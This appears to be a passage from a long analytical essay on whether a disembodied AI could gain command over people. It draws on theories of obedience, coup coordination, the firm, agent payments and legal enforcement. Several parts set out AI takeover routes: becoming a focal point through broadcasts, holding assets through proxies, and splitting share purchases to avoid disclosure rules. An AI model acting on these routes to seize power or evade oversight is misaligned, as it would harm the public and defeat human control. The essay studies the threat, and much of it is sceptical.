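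Selection bias makes any estimate of how often a small force succeeds almost useless, because most of the failures are missing from the count. It does less harm to the observation that successful rulers started with some kind of organisation, since anyone who had conquered a country purely by correspondence would be famous. The record does leave out people who sent orders to strangers and got no reply. Hardly anyone keeps such letters, so nobody knows how many people have tried.

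## Why do people obey rulers weaker than themselves?

Few rulers who governed by letter or telegram could have beaten three of their own subjects in a fight, yet people obeyed them. Political writers tried to explain this kind of obedience long before the telegraph, and several of the best known concluded that a ruler's power consists of other people's cooperation. If they are right, the ruler's own body contributes very little, which supports the argument that an AI could rule without one. But their explanations of why people cooperate give less reason to think that a newcomer could rule.

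### The tyrant's two hands

Étienne de La Boétie was a French student, perhaps only eighteen, when he wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated by Harry Kurz, 1942) in about 1548. He asked why a million people would put up with mistreatment from one man, often a feeble one. He didn't think cowardice could explain it. Two people might fear one man, and possibly ten might, but a thousand cities could hardly all fear somebody with "only two eyes, only two hands, only one body". La Boétie argued that the tyrant relied on his subjects to spy on and beat one another for him, so they didn't need to attack him. If they simply stopped supporting him, he would fall.

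La Boétie explained obedience to tyrants partly by habit: the first generation submits to force, but their children have known nothing else and obey willingly. He put more weight on a chain of dependants, which he called the secret of domination. The tyrant listens to five or six people, who share in his plunder. Six hundred more profit under those six, and they in turn maintain six thousand, who govern provinces and handle money. The chain eventually includes millions. He thought the guards at the palace gate were mostly for show, and said that Roman emperors were killed by their own guards more often than they were saved by them.

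The numbers are rhetorical, but they illustrate how little of the ruling the tyrant has to do in person. He deals with six people, and everyone further down gets orders and rewards from somebody else. The chain also makes La Boétie's remedy, refusing to serve, harder than he suggests. The people who profit from the tyranny don't want to end it, and a peasant who refuses on his own still faces a tax collector who obeys.

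La Boétie also wrote that the kings of Assyria showed themselves in public as seldom as possible. Whole nations, he said, obeyed them without knowing what sort of master they had, or even whether they had one, "fearing by report someone they had never seen". He was repeating ancient stories, so this is poor evidence about Assyria. Still, an unseen king could plausibly keep control, because his subjects would have seen plenty of his soldiers and tax collectors.

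### Hume on guards and opinion

Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume took up the same puzzle in *Of the First Principles of Government*. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he wrote, so their governors have nothing to support them but opinion. Hume accepted that a few armed men can terrorise a large unarmed crowd. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Fear of the soldiers can explain why the subjects obey, but not why the soldiers do. If other soldiers force them to, we still have to explain why those others obey.

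Hume divided opinion into three kinds:

- *Opinion of interest* is the sense that government is useful in general, together with the belief that the present one is about as good as any other that people could easily set up.
- *Opinion of right to power* is the belief that these particular rulers are entitled to rule. He thought it came largely from age, since people grow attached to old governments and even to their names. It is close to what this subject's later writers, Max Weber above all, called legitimacy.
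- *Opinion of right to property* is the belief that owners are entitled to what they own. United Furniture relied on this when it told drivers whom it had just fired to bring back its trucks.

People also obey out of fear, affection or hope of a reward, but Hume called these motives secondary because each works only for someone who already has authority. An official's promise of favours works only if people expect that the official can grant them. One man's bodily force reaches only a short distance, so people who fear a tyrant mostly fear what others will do on his orders. Hume therefore argued that a tyrant's power beyond that distance must rest on people's own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

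That last phrase leaves open the possibility that a tyrant could rule without general support. The peasants and all his guards might despise him but still obey, because each of them presumes that the rest are loyal. Hume didn't develop the idea.

### How cooperation stops

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this line of thought into practical advice for resistance movements. In a passage that the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) reproduces, he reasons that a ruler has no more power in himself than any other individual, so the power to rule must come from outside him. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of it:

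1. authority, meaning how far people accept the ruler's right to command
2. the number of people who obey or help, and how they organise
3. the skills and knowledge of those people
4. intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith
5. material resources, including money, transport and means of communication
6. sanctions, meaning the punishments that the ruler can use

A ruler doesn't need a strong body, or perhaps any body, to have access to all six. But each depends on other people's cooperation, so the ruler can lose any of them.

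If people stop accepting a ruler's right to command, some of them stop helping him. Workers strike, and officials fail to carry out instructions. The ruler then has to rely more on punishment, which requires loyal police and soldiers. Even then, punishment restores his power only if it frightens people back into cooperating. If the police become lax and the soldiers mutiny, he can't punish anyone and has no more power than an ordinary person. Sharp adds that rulers need more help the more detailed their control is. A regime that only wants the streets quiet needs much less cooperation than one that wants the steelworks to run.

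Sharp argues that for refusal to work, large numbers of people have to refuse at the same time and keep refusing while the ruler punishes them. They usually need organisations of their own, such as unions, churches or town councils, because a united ruling minority can deal with isolated people one by one. He does not share La Boétie's hope that a people need only wish to be free.

### Where consent seems to be missing

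In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who admires Sharp, argues that Sharp's division of people into rulers and subjects is too simple. It leaves out structures such as markets and bureaucracy, which keep people in line without anyone having to agree to a ruler. The workers in a factory could in principle all leave and start production somewhere else, but the new site would belong to somebody, the police would evict them, and the old company would hire replacements. A bureaucracy also fits the division badly, since nearly everyone in it has both superiors and subordinates. Martin also cites Iran's revolution of 1978–79. Iranians won it largely by nonviolent means, but it soon produced a new centralised repression, partly because the Shah's bureaucracy and army were still there to be used.

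Martin himself acknowledges that Sharp could count technology as a material resource and, with some stretching, bureaucracy as a human resource. A ruler also needs the cooperation of police, soldiers and officials, so concentrating power in the state doesn't make the state independent of people. But Martin thinks structures enter the theory only as an afterthought. Nearly three decades later, in *Gene Sharp, The politics of nonviolent action* (2017), he still allowed that the framework might be simplistic, but defended it as more useful to activists than any alternative. That is a good reason for activists to use it, but it could still be a poor description of an ordinary company or ministry.

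If people obey mainly out of routine, an AI could gain their obedience by occupying the right position, without persuading anyone. A payments clerk, for example, doesn't reconsider every morning whether the finance director has the right to give orders. But an AI that held no such position wouldn't get this obedience, even with excellent arguments.

In *Gene Sharp's theory of power* (1993), Kate McGuinness makes the more fundamental objection that some domination doesn't involve the consent of the dominated. She takes two cases from an earlier critique by Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer. In one, an invader wants a thinly populated territory but not its people, so it can drive them out or kill them. In the other, the invader brings enough soldiers to control the population, as in Norway during the Second World War, where one for every ten inhabitants was enough. She argues that men's power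 over women has often worked in similar ways. Classic writers on the social contract treated marriage as part of nature, so they never counted women among those who could give or refuse consent. Men have also used violence to control women without their consent. And a mother can't withdraw care as a tactic without harming the child.

At a seminar on the article, the peace researcher Michael Randle answered that Sharp includes fear of punishment among the reasons people obey, so Sharp's theory is more about cooperation and compliance than consent. Randle added that the power to coerce depends on the coercers holding together. McGuinness conceded that she should have given Sharp more benefit of the doubt and left more room for women's resistance. But she maintained that while an invader's soldiers could withdraw their cooperation, the people they are driving out can't do it for them. Another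 participant, Howard Clark, gave the example of Kosovo, where Albanians made up 90% of the population and were refusing to cooperate with Serbian rulers who didn't need their cooperation.

McGuinness seems to be right about this, but a narrower claim still holds. Every ruler so far has needed willing help from somebody, though not necessarily from the people they ruled. How many helpers a ruler needs depends on what the ruler wants; for example, emptying a province of its people takes fewer willing helpers than governing it.

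### An officer decides

People who hate a ruler and would be better off without him often fail to act together. Habit and profit don't explain this, but each person may be waiting for the others. In a *coordination game*, according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, everyone has an incentive to do what others are doing, so each person chooses based on what they believe the others will do.

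The economist Thomas Schelling gave a peaceful example. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't agree on a place beforehand, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth is a focal point even though it has no authority over anybody, and Kokotajlo thought a successful conqueror was a focal point too.

Choosing sides in a coup is similar, except that a mistake can be fatal. Suppose an officer would gain 4, on some scale of costs and benefits, by joining the winning side. Joining the losing side would cost 6, and staying out is worth 0. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, the expected value of joining it is

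4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6.

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. When the officers all put the chance at 0.5, joining is worth −1 to each of them, so they stay in barracks. Then the plotters announce on the radio that the army is behind them, and the shared estimate rises to 0.7. Joining is now worth +1, so the officers join, even though no one has gained any weapons.

Both sides can change this threshold by making threats, if people believe them. If the government would punish failure so harshly that losing cost 16 instead of 6, the officer would need a chance of success above 0.8, and the same broadcast would fail. If the plotters threatened people who stayed neutral, so that staying out cost 2 whenever the coup succeeded, the original threshold would drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

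The officers' estimate of *p* affects whether the coup succeeds, unlike a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the rain. If they all think the coup will probably win and join it, it probably will, but if they all think it will probably lose, they stay out and it loses. A coup in the same army, with the same weapons and grievances, can therefore succeed or fail depending on what the officers expect.

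The estimate also has to be shared. If the plotters telephone only one officer, however persuasively, the officer knows that the others haven't had the call, expects them to stay in barracks, and so has good reason to stay there too. After a broadcast, the officer knows that the others have heard it, and that they know everyone else has. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*. It helps explain why jeering at Ceaușescu's rally was so dangerous to him. Many Romanians presumably disliked him already, but a live broadcast let them know that millions of others had just seen him lose control of a crowd.

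### Coups in practice

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* tests this account on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. It also draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and in-depth studies of seven cases in Ghana and the Soviet coup of 1991. Other scholars had treated coups as small battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election among officers. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers' lives.

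This explains why plotters head for the radio station so early. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh describes how plotters seize the main broadcaster, shut down the others and announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature and is meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations". Commanders who believe it support the plotters and suppress opposition, which makes it true. In *Seizing Power* (2016), a review of Singh's book of the same name, Mitchell Sutton reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". The importance of expectations also explains why strong coups tend to be quiet, since plotters who have to do a lot of shooting have usually failed to convince people that they have won.

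In Moscow in 1991, the coup plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit men whose soldiers were deserting them. According to Orbach's summary, the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The weaker side won by spreading a more persuasive story, though Yeltsin was already an elected president.

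The theory has some trouble explaining coups that failed even though the plotters got on the air. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, cites Turkey in 2016. Singh told On the Media that the plotters had silenced CNN Türk too late, and that their statement on state television lacked credibility because no leader was named or shown. If a general shows his face, people infer that he expects to win, since he would hardly risk it otherwise. This explanation is sensible, but it makes the theory easier to defend after the event, because any broadcast that fails to create the right expectations can be blamed on how it was done.

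The Strategy Bridge has a better counterexample, a coup attempt in Ghana in 1967. The plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers, which Singh counts in favour of his theory, but loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. The statistical evidence is also ambiguous. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often, and Singh takes this to mean that generals are better at shaping expectations, but Sutton notes that they may just command more soldiers.

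Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology. When German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power in July 1944, they told colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived, hardly anyone believed this, because both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied the centre of the city, and for some hours their sympathisers at the top of the army seemed to have the advantage. No one influential could support the rebels after the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against them himself if his generals didn't act.

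These cases count against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, but they fit the broader idea of coordination quite well. A Japanese general could change sides without believing in the emperor's divinity, as long as he thought most other officers would obey the emperor. What Hume called opinion of right to power makes some people much better focal points than others, so a few words from the emperor could have more effect than a thousand armed men.

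### A commander without a body

On all of these accounts, a ruler's lack of a body matters much less than it first appears. La Boétie's tyrant did almost none of the beating himself, so a ruler who could do none of it would be only slightly worse off. The Assyrian kings in his story did better by staying out of sight. Like an unpopular general, a disembodied AI could be secure even if nobody liked it, as long as people already expected one another to obey it.

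If nobody has appointed the AI, the officer's calculation comes out against joining. Suppose the AI announces that it is taking charge of an army, and each officer puts the chance that enough others will follow at 2%. Joining is then worth −5.8, so even an officer who thought the AI would govern well would do better to stay in barracks. Experiments on whether individuals will obey a machine can therefore settle only part of the third premise, that people would respond to an AI's orders much as they do to a human's, because people's guesses about whether others will obey matter at least as much as their own willingness.

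An AI could send a convincing private message to every officer at once, which no human plotter can do. But private messages leave each officer unsure of what the others have heard. Singh told On the Media that Twitter has this weakness, and that it was not yet clear whether social media could serve the same purpose as a broadcast. An AI that got onto every television channel would solve this problem. But people believe a general who goes on air largely because he risks a firing squad, and they would not know what an AI had to lose.

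Money might not make up for the lack of a recognised position. Hume observed that a rank of society can own a great deal and still have no share in power under the constitution, and he asked on what pretence any of its members could then claim authority. But if the constitution gives them even a small share, they can gradually extend it to match their wealth, as he thought the House of Commons had done in England. On that reasoning, an AI with a modest official role and growing resources would have better prospects than a much richer one with no role.

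So the fourth premise, that the sender of an order needs nothing else, is false as it stands. The sender also needs people to expect that others will obey, but still doesn't need a body. That expectation can disappear very quickly, as Ceaușescu found, and a commander who relied on it alone would then have no power left. Armed machines are the one exception, which Hume had no reason to consider. He traced every emperor's power back to guards who had opinions of their own. Machines would have no such opinions, so a ruler who controlled enough of them wouldn't need people to expect obedience from each other, at least until the machines needed repairs.

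## How much command can contracts and money buy?

A plumber deciding whether to take a job mostly has to guess whether the customer will pay, whereas an officer deciding whether to join a coup has to guess what all the other officers will do. Money can therefore get strangers to act for someone whom nobody recognises as a ruler, and it is easy to send digitally. But a customer who pays for a new tap buys only that job, and can't then send the plumber to fetch the children from school. An employer gets something closer to command.

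### Paying to decide later

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, considered a workman who moves from one department of a factory to another "because he is ordered to do so", not because the other department pays more. Economists usually explained such moves by prices. Coase asked why anyone needs to give orders if prices coordinate the economy.

Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. Someone has to find out the price and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for pay, to obey the employer's directions "within certain limits". The contract states the limits, and the employer decides the rest later. Coase added in a footnote that a contract with no limits would be voluntary slavery, and he cited a legal authority who held that it would be void, so an employer cannot legally buy unlimited command.

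He also considered whether firms exist because some people enjoy giving orders. Such people would have to pay to do it, by offering workers more than the market wage, but most people who direct others are paid for it. He allowed a few exceptions, such as small shopkeepers who were said to earn less than their own assistants. An AI that wanted power for its own sake would be another exception, and might outbid employers who only wanted the work done.

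In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) modelled the choice between a sales contract and an employment contract mathematically. Under a sales contract, the two sides fix the task and the price in advance. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within a *zone of acceptance*, the range of orders that an employee will follow without weighing each one. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that conditions favour employment when both the employer doesn't yet know which tasks will be useful and the worker cares less than the employer about which one is chosen. For example, an employer hiring a secretary doesn't know what letters will need typing, and the secretary has no great preference for one letter over another.

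Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, restates the model simply. The two sides compare the best decision they could fix now with the decisions a self-interested boss would make once the facts are known. Employment is better if it gives them a higher expected total payoff. Suppose a shop owner wants help on Saturday, when the shop is equally likely to be busy or quiet. The last column gives the least the helper would accept for each task.

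| Task | Worth to owner if busy | Worth to owner if quiet | Cost to helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $200 | $80 | $60 |
| Counting stock | $80 | $200 | $80 |
| Clearing an icy roof | $210 | $210 | $300 |

If the owner and the helper fix the task on Friday, their best choice is serving, which is worth $140 to her on average and costs him $60, for a joint gain of $80. If she can wait until Saturday morning to choose between serving and counting, she always gets $200 of value and his cost averages $70, so the joint gain rises to $130. They can share the extra $50 through the wage. With a fee of $80 for serving, she would gain $60 and he would gain $20, while a wage of $100 for a day under her direction would raise those gains to $100 and $30.

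If the agreement also covered the roof, the owner would send the helper up there every time, since $210 is more than $200. He would then want at least $300, which she wouldn't pay, so they leave the roof out. A buyer who valued a clear roof at $1,000 could afford to include it. Money can therefore widen the zone of acceptance a good deal, if the worker would do the task at some price. The same arithmetic holds when the owner is away from the shop, as long as she knows whether it is busy and can get a message to the helper.

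### Why the helper doesn't refuse on the day

Simon took the zone of acceptance from Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Barnard argued that an order has authority only if the recipient accepts it. People accept an order when they understand it, believe it fits the organisation's purpose and their own interests as a whole, and can carry it out. Hitler's order to Steiner failed the last condition because Steiner's army largely did not exist. Barnard thought the zone widens the more the rewards of belonging exceed the burdens, so people who are barely willing to stay will accept few orders. He also observed that people treat orders from a senior position as authoritative largely regardless of the ability of the person who holds it.

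In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that employers have no special authority. They compared an employer who tells an employee to type a letter to a shopper who tells a grocer which tin of tuna to hand over. If the employee or grocer refuses, almost all the employer or shopper can do is take their business elsewhere.

Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, accepts that the law won't force an employee to obey and treats dismissal as the employer's only sanction. Unlike a contractor who declines a task, an employee who disobeys breaks an agreement and may lose a job worth keeping. To make it worth keeping, the employer has to pay more than enough to compensate the worker for the work, and Raith calls the extra an "obedience wage premium".

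The size of the premium depends on how much the worker values the future. Suppose ignoring an unpleasant order would save him $45 of trouble but get him fired. If he values each week at 90% of the one before it, a premium of $5 a week is worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = $45 to him, just enough to make him obey. If he values each week at only 50% of the one before, because he thinks the employer may well have vanished by then, the same premium is worth only $5 to him and would have to rise to $45 a week. An AI whose accounts or servers might disappear at any moment would have to pay far more than an established company for the same obedience.

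An AI could avoid the premium by hiring people one task at a time. The costs of negotiation that Coase described shrink if software can conduct thousands of negotiations at once. Raith argues that contracting adapts work to changing needs just as well as employment does, since a contractor will also do whichever task the buyer needs that day. However, the contractor can decline or charge extra. This hardly matters when many people can do the same job, as with Uber drivers, because the buyer can offer a low price and somebody will probably accept.

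It matters much more when a project needs several particular people at the same time. If ten contractors each have an independent 90% chance of accepting, all ten will accept only 35% of the time. The buyer has to offer every contractor more to be fairly sure of a full crew, and Raith finds that this dependence favours employment. So an AI could get errands done fairly cheaply through odd-job websites, but it would probably need employees to run a furniture plant.

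### What the contract leaves open

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls spending ten days in the summer of 1983 with Sanford Grossman, trying to work out how a firm differs from a contract. At first they thought the difference was authority, but a supply contract can also give a buyer authority, such as the right to choose how many widgets the seller must deliver. They then noticed that they had been assuming contracts that covered everything. Real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, so someone has to decide about whatever is missing. Grossman and Hart concluded that owning an asset means having the right to decide how to use it when the contract doesn't specify. They called this right *residual control*, and Hart later developed the theory with John Moore.

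Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant's owner signs a long contract for coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later the important impurity turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can then demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be very expensive. If the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, he could order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal, and fire her if she refused.

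If an AI drafted better contracts than any lawyer, it would foresee more of these problems, but probably not all of them, so it would still do better to own the mine. If the law did not let it own one, it would need a *proxy*, a person or company that held the mine in its own name on the AI's behalf. The proxy would then decide everything their agreement left open. The AI would face the same problem with the computers it runs on, because whoever owns them has residual control over them.

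Ownership doesn't guarantee obedience either. If only one manager knows how to run the mine, she can demand an enormous raise before she changes the coal, so the owner gains very little from the purchase. She also has less reason to think of improvements than when she owned the mine, because the new owner can veto her ideas or take some of the gains. In Hart's theory, owners have the most power when they can replace the people who work for them.

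Money from investors and lenders brings further limits. According to Hart, venture capital contracts often give investors control of the board or extra votes if a young company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, so the founders lose control when they are already in trouble. In his work with Moore on debt, a manager could take the cash, and repays the lender only because the lender can otherwise seize the assets. An AI with no assets to seize would find it hard to borrow on those terms, and would have to rely on its earnings or on backers who kept control.

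### Software with a wallet

AI agents already pay for things, mostly with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched a protocol for this in 2025, called x402. It uses error code 402, "payment required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used. A payment goes like this:

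1. An agent requests something from a website, such as a page of market data.
2. The site returns the error code with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with the key to its wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The site, or a company acting for it, checks the signature, collects the money and releases the page.

An AI agent can buy something at a checkout without anyone approving the purchase, although a person has usually put the money in the wallet and can limit what the agent spends.

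By August 2026 businesses could accept payments from AI agents through Coinbase's standard business service, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026). *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026) describes rival systems that Mastercard and other companies are building, and cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle $3–5 trillion of consumer purchases by 2030. Most of that money would presumably belong to shoppers and be spent as they instructed, so handling it would give the agents no strategic leverage.

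Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*, reports that agents trade with one another millions of times a day and settle 98.8% of their payments in USDC, a stablecoin. Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can block any address from sending or receiving it. It could therefore stop nearly all of these payments, at least until the agents switched to another currency. They could switch to Bitcoin, which has no issuer, but most workers want money they can use to pay rent. An exchange or a bank therefore has to convert the coins at some point, and it can refuse.

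Sellers can refuse too. Amazon and JPMorgan block AI agents that are able to pay, according to Daodu's *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (2026). A website can't easily identify whom an agent works for. A small Boston company hopes to persuade the two firms to let agents in, using a protocol built on the same error code.

Payment companies can quickly cut off a human organisation. In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to it without a court order. WikiLeaks later said this had cut its revenue by 95%.

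### The fortune nobody has spent

Some Bitcoin users wanted WikiLeaks to switch to their currency, which was then less than two years old. Satoshi Nakamoto, its inventor, objected that the attention could destroy it. When the press linked the two anyway, Nakamoto wrote that WikiLeaks had kicked a hornet's nest and that the swarm was heading for Bitcoin. A day later he posted on the project's forum for the last time.

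Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* describes Nakamoto as starting with nothing and making billions of dollars from a single forum post. This makes it sound a little easier than it was, since Nakamoto also wrote the Bitcoin software, ran it, and spent about two years improving it with volunteers. But he did all of this online, under a false name, without having to meet anyone. His success is probably the best evidence that an AI without a body could get rich.

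But Nakamoto's fortune doesn't show what an anonymous billionaire can get other people to do, because he has apparently never spent it. Researchers estimate from the public record of transactions that he holds about 1.1 million bitcoins, worth tens of billions of dollars at recent prices. Apart from a few small early transfers, such as ten coins he sent to the programmer Hal Finney, they seem never to have moved. He may have died or lost the keys, or he may be cautious. Anyone can watch the addresses that researchers attribute to him, so a large payment would be news around the world within minutes and would probably lower the price of his remaining coins.

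Ordinary wealth attracts attention as well. Anyone who buys more than 5% of the voting shares of a company listed in the United States has to disclose within days who they are, where the money came from and what they intend. An AI could stay below such limits by splitting its purchases among many proxies, but it would have to trust all of them, and any one of them could expose the rest.

### Work that the buyer can't see

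Even when a payment goes through, the buyer has to find out whether anyone did the work. Gibbons describes a standard model of this problem, in which an employer pays according to a measurement that captures only part of what the employer wants. A building job, for example, might have two parts, laying blocks and waterproofing the wall behind them. If the builder puts effort *a* into the first and *b* into the second, the result is worth *a* + *b* to the buyer, and the effort costs the builder ½*a*² + ½*b*². The total gain is largest when the builder puts one unit into each, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. If the buyer sees only photographs of the blocks and the builder cares only about pay, the builder does no waterproofing, and the best possible contract gives a gain of 1 − ½ = ½. If the measurement has nothing to do with what the buyer wants, the best contract pays no bonus based on it.

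Real builders often do some of the unmeasured work out of pride or to protect their reputation, so the model underestimates how much of it gets done. The buyer could also hire an inspector, but an AI that acts only through data would have to judge the inspector by reports and photographs too, just as the East India Company's directors had to judge their agents by letters. Unlike the directors, it could demand live video and compare hundreds of reports for inconsistencies, which would catch a lot of cheating. The cost would rise with every part of the job that a camera couldn't show.

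### Two owners and their governments

Inspection is even harder when the work is illegal. People sell votes, verdicts and public offices, but a briber cannot sue a judge who takes the bribe and then rules the other way. The briber has to rely on trust, the promise of future bribes, or threats. Offers also lose much of their value when someone else is threatening the seller, as the Aztecs found when they offered tax relief.

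Mikhail Khodorkovsky's money bought him power for some years. He gained control of the oil company Yukos cheaply in a 1995 privatisation auction that his own bank ran, and in 1996 he was among the bankers who financed Boris Yeltsin's re-election. By 2003 he was probably the richest man in Russia. He was also funding opposition parties, and that February he complained about official corruption to President Vladimir Putin at a televised meeting. In October armed officers boarded his plane at a stop in Siberia and arrested him. The government demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil firm Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody.

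As the controlling shareholder, Khodorkovsky had every residual right that Hart describes, but only for as long as the state recognised him as the owner. Because of the 1995 auction, many Russians thought that he and the other tycoons had stolen their companies, so what Hume calls the opinion of right to property was weak. Yeltsin had been unpopular and short of money when Khodorkovsky helped him, but Putin didn't need Khodorkovsky.

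Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, was far more popular when he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest offering ever. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of its votes would fall from just over 50% to about 6%. His stake in its profits changed little, and he remained one of the richest people in China.

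## What force stands behind orders, contracts and property?

Neither Khodorkovsky nor Ma could use his money to stop his own government. Critics of the argument that power can be exercised through words think orders, contracts and share registers all have the same weakness, though it seldom shows. They say people honour these things because someone with a body will force them to, and stop when nobody will.

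### Words without the sword

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this objection in *Leviathan*, published in 1651, just after a civil war. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he wrote. A covenant, in his sense, is an agreement in which at least one side performs later. Suppose a farmer delivers grain in September and the buyer promises to pay at Christmas. If nobody can enforce the promise, the buyer's only reason to pay is pride in keeping his word, which Hobbes thought too rare to count on, especially in people who pursue wealth or command. The farmer foresees this and keeps his grain. A power strong enough to punish the buyer makes it safe for the farmer to deliver first, even if it never has to punish anyone.

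Hobbes reasoned about property in the same way. He argued that without a coercive power, everyone has a right to everything, so nobody owns anything. On his view, United Furniture owned its trucks only because a sheriff would have retrieved them if necessary, although no sheriff appears in the story.

Hobbes also doubted that intelligence could replace force. Aristotle had argued that wiser people were naturally fit to command. Hobbes answered that very few people are foolish enough to prefer being governed by others, and that people who think themselves wise almost never win a fight against people who are less sure of their own wisdom. Someone worried about superintelligence could fairly reply that Hobbes was comparing humans with other humans, and he thought they were roughly equal.

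In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the modern state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. He added that others may use force only as far as the state permits, and that force is neither the state's normal means nor its only one. A state does not need to own every weapon, but people must accept its claim, so that the police will arrest a gangster who comes to take a debtor's van but not a bailiff who does the same.

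### An unpaid invoice

Suppose a printing firm in Leeds delivers £2,000 worth of brochures to a company that doesn't pay. In England the dispute could go like this:

1. The printer emails a reminder. Many customers pay at this point, because they had forgotten or because they will want more brochures.
2. The printer writes again and threatens to sue.
3. The printer files a claim online, and the court sends it to the customer with a deadline for replying.
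4. If the customer doesn't reply, the printer asks for a *default judgment*, which the court enters without a hearing. If the customer disputes the bill, the two sides may settle, and otherwise a judge decides.
5. The customer now owes the money by order of a court. If it doesn't pay within a month, the judgment stays on a public register for six years, where lenders can see it.
6. The printer can ask the court to make the customer's bank hand over the money. It can also apply for a *warrant of control*, which authorises a bailiff to take the customer's goods and sell them.
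7. The bailiff sends a notice demanding payment and, if that fails, visits the customer's premises.

Everything before the visit is an exchange of data, unless the case goes to a courtroom hearing. Software could handle nearly all of this exchange, as long as it acted for a person or company that the court recognised.

Most claims never lead to a visit from bailiffs. Claimants brought 1,938,000 cases of all kinds in the county courts of England and Wales in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The courts held 54,000 trials and gave 1.2 million judgments, 93% of them by default. They issued 134,000 warrants of control, or about one for every nine judgments. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that claims rose to 571,250 in April to June 2026, an increase that the ministry put down mainly to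 unpaid charges for parking on private land. Only 12,000 claims went to trial in those three months, according to the Law Gazette (2026).

The ratio of warrants to judgments is only a rough guide to how often force is necessary. It was nearer one in five in 2024, and the Ministry of Justice warns that a few bulk users can shift the totals a lot. The figures also leave out High Court officers, whom creditors can use too, and a creditor who doesn't send a bailiff may have given up. The Civil Justice Council's *Enforcement* (2025) calls enforcement a "seriously weak aspect" of the civil courts and reports creditors' frustration with delays. So force is rare partly because the threat of it works, and partly because using it is slow and often not worth the trouble.

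Even professional debt collectors do a lot of their work from a distance. The Civil Justice Council reports that doorstep visits have fallen since reforms in 2014 because agents now collect more debts at an earlier stage. According to CIVEA (2025), a trade association whose members mostly collect unpaid taxes and fines for public bodies, its members' agents number just over 1,700 and recover more than £750 million a year. That is about £440,000 per agent.

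The bailiff who does visit has little power to use force. Under the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007*, agents may not use force against people, and must show proof of their identity and authority if the debtor asks. A court can authorise them to use reasonable force to enter premises. Bailiffs do face threats and violence, and a debtor who blocks the door commits an offence, so the police may come. The police can use force against a person, but by then somebody has had half a dozen chances to pay the printer's £2,000.

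### Doing without the courts

In 1963 the law professor Stewart Macaulay published a study of how companies, mostly in Wisconsin, used contracts. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Many of the businessmen gave little thought to the legal side of their deals. A buyer would send an order with terms printed on the back, and the seller would accept it on a form with different terms, so it was doubtful whether they had a binding contract. One maker of packaging checked its records and found this problem in well over half its orders. Buyers expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid for the seller's wasted materials, regardless of the contract's terms. When something went wrong, the two sides usually sorted it out by telephone without mentioning the contract or a lawsuit.

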